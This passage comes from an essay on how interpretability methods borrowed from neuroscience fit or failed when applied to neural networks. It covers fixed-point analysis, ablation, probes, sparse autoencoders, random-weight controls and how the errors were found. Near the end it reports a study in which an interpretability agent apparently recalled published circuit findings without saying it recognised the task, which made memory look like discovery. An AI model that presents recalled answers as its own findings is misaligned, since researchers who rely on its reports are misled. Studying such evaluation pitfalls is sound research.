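When λ is 1, the final position is the starting position plus the sum of all the pushes. If "great" contributes 2 and "slow" contributes −1, together they move the position by 1 in the positive direction. At λ = 0.99, a word still has 37 per cent of its effect after another 100 words.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the simplified account by using the linear approximation to predict the network's next state as it read test reviews. The predictions stayed close to the full network's states. This is a stronger test than plotting the states and seeing a line, because principal components can produce a line from a random walk. The fixed points and eigenvalues are computed from the update function, so they do not depend on which directions have the most variance.

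But a running total is only part of the explanation. With λ at 1, it is equivalent to a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed score and ignores word order. Such a model scores "not good" by adding the scores of "not" and "good". The recurrent networks were more accurate because they could use context. In *How Recurrent Networks Implement Contextual Processing in Sentiment Analysis* (2020), Maheswaranathan and Sussillo identified words such as "not" that briefly changed the effect of the words after them. Adding simple versions of these context effects to a bag-of-words model recovered more than 90 per cent of the recurrent network's advantage.

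### What the method needs

Fixed-point analysis requires an update function that can be applied repeatedly and differentiated. A recurrent network has one by construction, and researchers know it exactly, whereas neuroscientists have to estimate the brain's dynamics from recordings. The method works even if single units have no meaning on their own, because rotating the state with an orthogonal matrix O also rotates the fixed points and changes the Jacobian J to OJOᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues.

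Fixed-point analysis does not guarantee a useful account of a network. The network may have too many fixed points to summarise, or it may compute its answer while its state moves quickly between them. A changing input can also keep the state far from any fixed point found with the input held constant. An eigenvalue near 1 shows only that the network can preserve information along the corresponding direction. To show that the network uses this memory, a researcher also has to find out which inputs move the state along that direction and whether the output depends on it.

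The method does not carry over directly to an ordinary transformer, because each layer has its own weights and the model does not repeatedly apply one function to a state of fixed size. State-space models are closer to the original setting. In Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, each layer updates a state with:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Given the layer's inputs, this update is linear in the state, so researchers don't need to approximate it. Aₜ is also diagonal, so its diagonal entries are its eigenvalues and show how much of each coordinate the step keeps.

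Aₜ changes with the input, which makes fixed-point analysis difficult. If one coordinate has entries of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.1 on three successive tokens, only about 10 per cent of its original value remains, although two of the three steps preserved almost all of it. Memory therefore depends on the product of the entries along a particular text, and no single fixed point describes it. The inputs to each layer also depend on the layers below, which contain non-linear steps. The eigenvalues can show how long a layer keeps a value, but researchers need other methods to find out what the value represents.

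## What separated the methods that fit from those that did not

A transformer's design shows that it does not apply one function repeatedly, so researchers could rule out ordinary fixed-point analysis without an experiment. Other mismatches were harder to see in advance. In the table, "beforehand" means before applying the method to a trained network, using only the architecture, the task, existing theory or an example with two or three units.

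| Method | Assumption carried over | Did the network meet it? | Could researchers have checked beforehand? | Test that exposed or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | The most selective units matter most | Not for overall accuracy, partly for single classes | No | Ablating units; training networks to be less selective |
| Ablation in language models | The damage shows what a component contributed | Not where later components compensate | That it could fail, yes; how much, no | Comparing direct and total effects |
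| Naming single units | Each unit has one meaning | Not in the residual stream, sometimes in MLP layers | For the stream, yes; for MLP neurons, no | Several collections of text; random directions |
| Decoding | The network uses what a probe can read | Sometimes | That it could fail, yes; in which networks, no | Removing or patching the information |
| Editing or patching one place | A function is located wherever changing the activity or weights works | Not reliably | Yes, from the formulas | Editing other places; random weights |
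| Similarity scores and principal components | Activity that varies most matters most | Not reliably | Yes, from the formulas | Changing the scores but not the outputs; features of known importance |
| Sparse autoencoders | The sparsest description gives the network's features | Partly | Partly: theory warned that the solution might not be unique | Artificial features; repeated runs; random controls |
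| Fourier analysis of modular addition | A few waves describe the activity | Yes | That waves suit the task, yes; that training finds them, no | Removing the waves, and separately everything else |
| Tuning curves in an image classifier | A unit responds to a property that researchers can vary | For curve detectors, yes; for many other units, no | Only that single units could have a meaning | Reading the weights and writing new ones |
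| Fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks | The network repeats one update, and its fixed points explain what it does | Yes, for most of the sentiment task | The repetition, yes; the role of fixed points, no | Predicting the network's states on new reviews |

Several of the failures appear in examples small enough to work through on paper. Two units are enough to show that a network can ignore information a probe reads perfectly, or that a similarity score can stay near 1 after a layer loses a feature. But these examples show only that a method can fail. For instance, an OR gate can't be used to work out how much a language model compensates for a missing layer.

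The methods that fit did not pass a complete check beforehand either. Researchers could establish only that they were reasonable to try.

### Support from the architecture or the task

A borrowed method should be safer if its assumption follows from the network's architecture or task rather than from a resemblance to brains. Fourier analysis had this support because modular addition is periodic, tuning curves because a ReLU on each unit gives an image classifier a privileged basis, and fixed-point analysis because a recurrent network applies the same function at every step. The assumption that the most selective units matter most had no similar support.

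This criterion also helps explain when ablation is sound. In the modular addition network, only linear steps follow the MLP layer, so removing part of the layer's activity changes the output by exactly that part's direct effect. In GPT-2 small, the removal can also change what later heads output, so the total effect may differ from the direct effect.

Tuning curves show that a method can suit a network's architecture and still not give a simple description of every unit. Every unit in InceptionV1's convolutional layers has the same ReLU, and this architecture makes it reasonable to ask what each unit responds to. Training determines whether the answer is simple. Some units detect curves, while another responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

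The mathematical argument for sparse coding was conditional, so the method's partial fit need not count against the criterion. A sparse method can recover a network's features if they are directions, few are active at once, and only one sparse description fits. Neither the architecture nor the task guarantees all three conditions. Heap and colleagues point out that a concept like "serendipitous" appears only rarely in language, which gives some reason to expect sparsity there. They see less reason to expect it in chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Yet autoencoders did find meaningful structure in trained chess networks.

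Researchers can also easily think of a supporting argument after seeing the result. Ordinary addition is not periodic, so this criterion might have discouraged them from using Fourier analysis on language models, which turned out to use waves suited to decimal numbers. Someone who first gives the decimal explanation after finding the waves has not tested it.

### A prediction that could turn out false

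Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers should turn their intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They give four versions of a hypothesis about neurons that are selective for a feature:

- Very weak: these neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nothing could refute this, because "foundation" is too vague.
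- Weak: if selectivity is important, networks should contain such neurons. This could be false, but finding the neurons would not show that they do anything.
- Average: removing the neurons should lower test accuracy.
- Strong: removing neurons selective for curves, for example, should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If combinations of neurons matter more, removing a curve direction that is not aligned with any single neuron should do more damage.

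A well-known "sentiment neuron" in a recurrent language model satisfies the weak version. It fails the average version, because a 2019 study by Donnelly and Roegiest, cited by Leavitt and Morcos, found that removing it had minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. This failure is ambiguous, though, because other neurons may carry the same information. The strong version has the same weakness because it also relies on ablation.

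A prediction can also come true when the assumption behind it is false. Rewriting a fact in a middle MLP layer worked, as Meng and colleagues predicted, but so did rewriting it in other layers. Suppose an edit succeeds 99 per cent of the time in the layer that stores a fact and 96 per cent of the time in any other layer. A successful edit is then almost no evidence that the chosen layer stores the fact, because the likelihood ratio is only 99 to 96. If edits to other layers succeeded 5 per cent of the time, the ratio would be about 20 to 1.

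The prediction must therefore be one that would probably fail if the assumption were false. The modular addition network kept its performance with only ten directions of its MLP activity, which would have been very unlikely if it had relied on the rest. But this test alone could not distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because that required testing cases where the two formulas give different predictions.

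### Controls without the structure

A method that detects what a network has learned should give a different result for a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem most relevant to a classifier's decision. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map.

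The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of the training examples. Gradient maps changed in both tests, as they should. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, stayed almost the same however much of the classifier the researchers randomised. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

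The result for another method, Integrated Gradients, depended on how the researchers compared the maps. This method multiplies averaged gradients by the input, so the outline of a bird stayed visible even with random weights. The maps remained correlated when the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When they included this, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

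*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. If each of 10,000 tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 500 will be positive by chance.

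A large dictionary of latents can also produce matches by chance. For concepts such as sentiment or the language of a text, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. In one setting, an autoencoder with random, fixed dictionary directions scored 0.70 on average, the same as a normal autoencoder. Guessing would score 0.50. They argue that among tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably match a concept by chance.

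Correcting for the number of tests is not enough if a random network contains the information that a probe is trained to predict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe on a BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It therefore recommends comparing a result with results from random networks as well as with chance. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

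Random controls would have caught several of the failures in the table. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a strong effect in a layer with random weights, and autoencoder latents in random networks had convincing descriptions. For single units, random directions can be the control. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, which agrees with the result for BERT.

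Class selectivity would have passed a random control, because robust category-selective units appear only after training, but it is still a poor guide to which units a network depends on. A random control can show that training produced a structure, but not that the network uses it.

Failing the control does not prove that a method is wrong, because an autoencoder could be correctly describing sparse structure that a random network has passed on from its input. The result also depends on the model and on how the random weights are chosen. Heap and colleagues note that in earlier work, descriptions of latents distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers well, but in their own largest model the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. On several measures, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than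 the model's actual starting weights did.

Randomising a network's weights changes what it has learned, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that it may also make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A saliency method could then pass the sanity check because the noise changed its map, rather than because the map depended on what the network had learned.

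*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more specific controls, such as randomising one block of layers, rotating the residual stream, or using a partly trained network. A partly trained network can show when structures such as the frequencies in the modular addition network appear during training.

### The same answer on repeated runs

Sparse autoencoders partly fail this test, since many latents do not reappear when researchers change the starting weights. But many methods pass it automatically. Class selectivity and CKA always give the same scores for the same network and images, and principal components find similar smooth curves across long random walks. Absorption can also recur in every run.

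Getting the same explanation on every run does not show that it is the only one that fits. In an OR gate, for example, "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" explain the behaviour equally well, but a search that always tries A first will return A every time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases where several causes are each sufficient, and recommends more varied interventions, such as removing A and B together.

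When a result fails the test, researchers can still make claims about the region that a set of unstable latents covers.

None of the four criteria alone separates the methods that fit from those that did not. The methods that fit best made assumptions that the architecture or the task supported, and then passed a test they would probably have failed if those assumptions were false. Random controls and repeated runs are more useful for exposing weak evidence than for confirming that a method fits.

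### Which cases the principles of Hu and colleagues would have caught

In addition to five principles for inferring mechanisms, Hu and colleagues propose a preliminary one, that researchers should always ask how much an interpretation depends on the way they measured. Asking this would have revealed that the importance of some units changed when researchers looked at the worst-hit class instead of overall accuracy, and that similarity scores could change while a network's outputs stayed the same.

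Researchers should treat it as a hypothesis that a neuron, a head or a latent is the right thing to study, even if a method gives clear results for it. Doing so would have caught the misleading labels for BERT's coordinates. Researchers should also distinguish information a network represents from information it uses, which many decoding studies failed to do.

Another principle is to distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. Changing a component may affect the output without revealing what the component normally does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation the component performs, then predicting what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged. Had researchers done this for fact editing, they could have predicted that edits to other layers would fail and discovered that they did not.

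Researchers should then ask how the components' roles fit together. Hu and colleagues give the example of a study by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016), in which mice had to wait before making a movement. Neurons on both sides of the motor cortex were active during the delay, and their activity predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern recovered rapidly, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover by the end of the delay. Either side could maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other. Researchers also had to intervene at several sites to find the redundancy among attention heads in GPT-2 small.

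The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and use it to reconsider what to study. Researchers who followed it would have noticed the unstable latents and looked at the regions those latents cover.

This test favors the principles because Hu and colleagues use several of the same cases as examples, including class selectivity, self-repair and unstable latents. The principles could miss problems like absorption, which can recur across runs and involve latents that affect the model's answers. Detecting absorption required a task with a known answer for every word, and researchers rarely have one.

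He et al. offer a different guide, based on David Marr's three levels of analysis, which are what a system computes, what algorithm it uses, and how that algorithm is physically implemented. A cash register, for example, computes sums, may do so by adding digits and carrying, and may be built from gears or silicon. Separating these levels would discourage researchers from inferring a network's algorithm from its representations alone. Clock and pizza networks, for instance, both place numbers on circles but use different algorithms. But separating the levels does not show whether a network satisfies a method's assumptions.

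### Whether researchers can know in advance

Bad assumptions are easy to identify after an experiment has exposed them. Researchers learned how much language models compensate for damage when they ablated the models' components, and they learned that some units had simple tuning curves when they measured them. On this view, it is normal for some borrowed methods not to fit, and a field that demanded proof of fit in advance would have missed the ones that worked.

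Even advocates of stricter testing accept part of this argument. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, from its recommendations. It also acknowledges that when redundancy depends on context, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal it. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step. They describe how researchers found faults in saliency methods and designed better ones, which also turned out to have significant faults, and they take this as evidence that iteration and replication are important. Testing some assumptions also requires new tools, such as the training penalty Leavitt and Morcos developed to study class selectivity.

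This justifies trying a method before knowing whether it fits, but not relying on its results before checking them. Several of the assumptions in the table fail in examples with only two or three units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several of its controls require no retraining and take at most one pass through the network. The harm done by a method that doesn't fit also depends on how people use its results before the problem is found. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 system for detecting shadows in ultrasound images that used Guided Backpropagation, one of the methods that failed their tests.

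## Who noticed the errors, and how

Researchers could have found several of these errors with pencil and paper, but they usually found them in other ways. Some got an unexpected result while experimenting on a network. Others read something that made them doubt a method, or worked out from its formula what it responds to. If hands-on experience were the main protection against bad borrowed methods, ordinary experiments would have exposed most of the errors, and the most experienced groups would have caught them first.

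Nearly every error took an experiment to demonstrate, so we also need to ask what led the discoverers to run it.

### Surprises during experiments

The discovery of backup heads in GPT-2 small is the clearest case of an error surfacing during ordinary work. Wang and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, had noticed that each type of head in their explanation came in several copies. They knocked out all the name movers they knew of to check that they hadn't missed any, and were surprised that the model could still do the task.

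The researchers compared their 26-head explanation with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit. In their most basic test, which knocked out all the heads outside each explanation, the simpler one looked better. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, while the 26-head explanation was off by 0.46. The simpler explanation's gaps showed only when the researchers removed further heads from both it and the full model.

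They guessed that dropout caused the effect, but McGrath and colleagues later found the same effect in a model trained without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind also came across self-repair while working on something else. They were trying to automate ablation studies, which led them to look at how a network changes under repeated ablation. They measured a layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer may also break later ones. It was usually smaller, so they looked for the reason in the later layers and found that these compensated for the removed layer.

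The researchers noticed a problem because they had both measures and a definite expectation about how the two should compare. Either measure alone would have looked reasonable. The discovery also mattered for their original project, since a program that selects what to ablate by total effect would be using a misleading measure.

Bolukbasi and colleagues were naming coordinates in BERT when they found that the names changed with the collection of text. They noticed the error because they varied the data. More sentences from the same collection would only have made them more confident in the wrong name. Wang and colleagues later cited this result as a warning that explanations can easily mislead, and adopted stricter criteria for their own explanation, including the completeness test.

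### A doubt from neuroscience

The doubt about class selectivity came from neuroscience. Ari Morcos had a doctorate in neurobiology from Harvard when he worked on the question at DeepMind. In their review, Barrett, Morcos and colleagues list several studies in which ambiguously tuned brain cells carried information about a task, including a 2016 study by Morcos and Christopher Harvey. Barrett and colleagues say these findings raise the question of how important clearly tuned neurons are, and they present ablation as the way to answer it.

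The test also came from neuroscience. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) say it was inspired by decades of experiments on the effects of damage. They call the result surprising, but say it resembles recent work on the brain.

By then researchers had been reporting units that respond to whole object categories for about six years. More than two and a half years after the correction, Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020) still described selectivity as widely used, partly because it is intuitive. Some researchers may have used it without believing that selective units matter most.

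The same researchers made other mistakes despite their training in neuroscience. Barrett and colleagues recommended dimensionality reduction and canonical correlation analysis. They praised correlation-based comparisons as objective, unlike comparing receptive fields by eye, but an objective score can still measure the wrong thing.

David Barrett had also co-written *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, a 2016 paper about model biological networks. The 2018 review cites it in the section on ablation, but that section's interpretation of the selectivity experiments does not mention compensation as a reason why removing a selective unit might do little harm. McGrath and colleagues made this connection in 2023, warning that earlier ablation studies, including the one on selectivity, could not be interpreted from the total effect alone.

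### Small models and deliberate tests

Identifying superposition took both experience and theory. In 2020, Olah and colleagues examined an image classifier unit by unit and reported that some units had several unrelated meanings. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues used toy models to explain when it helps a network to share units among features. They could choose the features in a toy model themselves, so they knew the correct reading of each unit, which nobody knows for a real image classifier even after long experience with it.

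In several other cases the researchers were testing a method. Hase and colleagues edited other layers to check a recent claim about where models store facts. Davari and colleagues worked out from the formula for CKA how far a few inputs could move the score, then changed real networks to match. Jonas says in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that the goal of the microprocessor study was to highlight deficiencies in the "understanding" that current techniques give of computing systems.

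The table shows roughly how long each mistaken reading lasted before researchers exposed it. The dates are publication dates, so they only approximate when people held each belief.

| Mistaken reading | In use by | Exposed | Relevant work already in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most selective units matter most | 2012 | 2018 | Brain cells with ambiguous but informative tuning, from 2006 |
| The damage from an ablation shows what a component contributed | 2018 | 2022 to 2023 | The Sprague effect, 1960s; compensation for lost neurons, 2016 |
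| A unit's strongest responses show its meaning | 2014 | 2021 | Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, 2013 |
| The network uses what a probe can read | 2016 | 2020 | The critique of the "decoder's dictum", 2019 |
| A successful edit shows where a fact is stored | 2022 | 2023 | Misleading effects of silencing a songbird's forebrain, 2015 |
| A high similarity score means similar computation | 2019 | 2021 to 2022 | Misleading principal components of random walks, 2018 |
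| A sparse autoencoder's latents are the network's own features | 2023 | 2024 to 2026 | Random-weight tests of saliency maps, 2018 |

The last column lists older papers that could have served as warnings, but they are easier to find now that we know what went wrong. In 2022, for example, few people would have thought to read songbird research before editing facts in GPT-2 XL.

### Warnings that did not prevent the error

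The critique of decoding came much closer in time to the error that followed. Haufe and colleagues explained in 2014 why a decoder's weights do not show where a signal is. McGrath and colleagues trace the use of probes for studying neural network training to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. In 2019 Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argued that decoding does not establish what the brain represents. Ravichander and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues made a similar point about language models in 2020, and Tiwari and colleagues were still finding unreliable probe weights in 2026.

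This history shows that a published warning may not reach the people who need it. Some researchers may have read the critique and avoided the mistake, but they would have had no error to report, so this history would not include them.

The history of sparse autoencoders is the strongest evidence against relying on experience to catch errors. The groups that developed the method for language models in 2023 included some of the people who knew those models best, and others soon applied it to much larger models. But Heap and colleagues published their comparison with random networks only in 2025, and Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries tied to random directions only in 2026. A test with random weights had been available since 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues used one on saliency maps.

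The early researchers had considered the possibility, but a reassuring control experiment on a one-layer transformer made them too confident about what would happen in a large model.

Interpretability researchers may also learn less from experience than engineers do. An engineer who makes a bad change to an image classifier sees its accuracy fall, but giving a unit the wrong name doesn't change how the network works. A researcher could therefore name units for years without finding out which names were wrong, unless some of the work included a test that a wrong name would fail.

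### Which field saw the limits more clearly

The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* (2026) argues that machine-learning researchers and a few philosophers have recognised the limits of neuroscience's tools, but that these limits are still missing from neuroscientists' own discussions. It points to misleading evidence of localisation and to low-dimensional summaries that fail on new data. It also cites a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

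These examples support the claim about machine learning better than the claim about neuroscience. Neuroscientists wrote several of the earliest warnings, including the critique of decoding. The essay itself says that people have known for nearly a decade that these tools can fail on even modestly complex circuits, and that neuroscientists still use them largely because they lack better ones.

If machine learning researchers did see the limits of these methods sooner than neuroscientists, their better access to the networks they study could explain much of the difference. Neuroscientists cannot randomise a brain's weights or retrain it from a different starting point.

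According to the essay, machine-learning researchers often reinvent neuroscience's tools without meaning to. This may help explain why old errors return, since someone who reinvents a tool has no particular reason to look up what its earlier users learned about its faults.

### AI agents that already know the answer

Language models now do some of this research, and they were trained on far more of the literature than any person has read. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. They gave it the components involved in six tasks that human researchers had already analysed, including the name task in GPT-2 small. The agent proposed hypotheses and ran experiments to work out what each component did, using its tools about 14 times per component. Another language model, GPT-5, judged whether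 its explanations matched the published ones.

The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a version that saw one fixed set of results and answered straight away. The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the name task, without letting it run experiments. It listed the three name movers and the four heads that steer them away from the repeated name, all with the correct layer and head numbers. During the analysis it had never said it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. It could also guess an explanation close to the published one on some other tasks.

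To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Performance barely changed until about 70 per cent of the results were shuffled, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent was using the experiments, since an agent that was only reciting what it had read should have been unaffected. The stable performance before the fall is ambiguous, because the agent could have been filling the gaps from memory or still picking out the real pattern.

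In the literature, human researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 pieces of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. The label may still describe the head on some inputs, but an agent that relied on memory would have repeated it without finding the exceptions.

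Because an agent can match published work by recalling it, Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this idea to score groups of heads from −1 to 1. Across the five tasks tested, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. On average, the agent's groups scored between the published and random groups.

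The study is only indirect evidence about human researchers. It shows that someone who has read the answer can appear to have discovered it, and that a doubtful label can spread through reading alone. But Claude was recalling findings, which is different from reading a criticism of a method. The critique of decoding, for instance, would have given a researcher a reason to run an experiment.

### Errors that left no record

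We can count only the errors that somebody caught and wrote about. A researcher who mislabels a unit and notices the same day has nothing to publish, so the record probably understates how often hands-on work catches mistakes, especially small ones. It also omits errors that nobody has noticed, which makes researchers look better at catching mistakes than they are.

The same problem affects the delays in the table. Readings that became popular around 2012 took about six years to correct, while those from 2022 and 2023 took one to three. Researchers may have become quicker to check each other's work, but the recent delays would look short even if they hadn't, because a mistake from 2023 that takes six years to correct cannot be in the table yet.

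Papers also usually give each author's employer but not the field they trained in. Morcos's training in neuroscience is well documented, but one neuroscientist catching one error doesn't show that neuroscientists are better at catching them, particularly since he and his colleagues recommended other methods that later misled people. Papers also vary in how fully they describe how a discovery happened. Wang and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues describe being surprised, but a paper that presents a finished argument may leave out any accident that led to it.

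No published study appears to have directly compared how well different researchers notice these errors. In a fair comparison, the organisers would build a network's mechanism by hand, then give that network and a method that does not fit it to people with different training and experience. They could have some participants read the relevant criticisms first, then see who noticed the problem.
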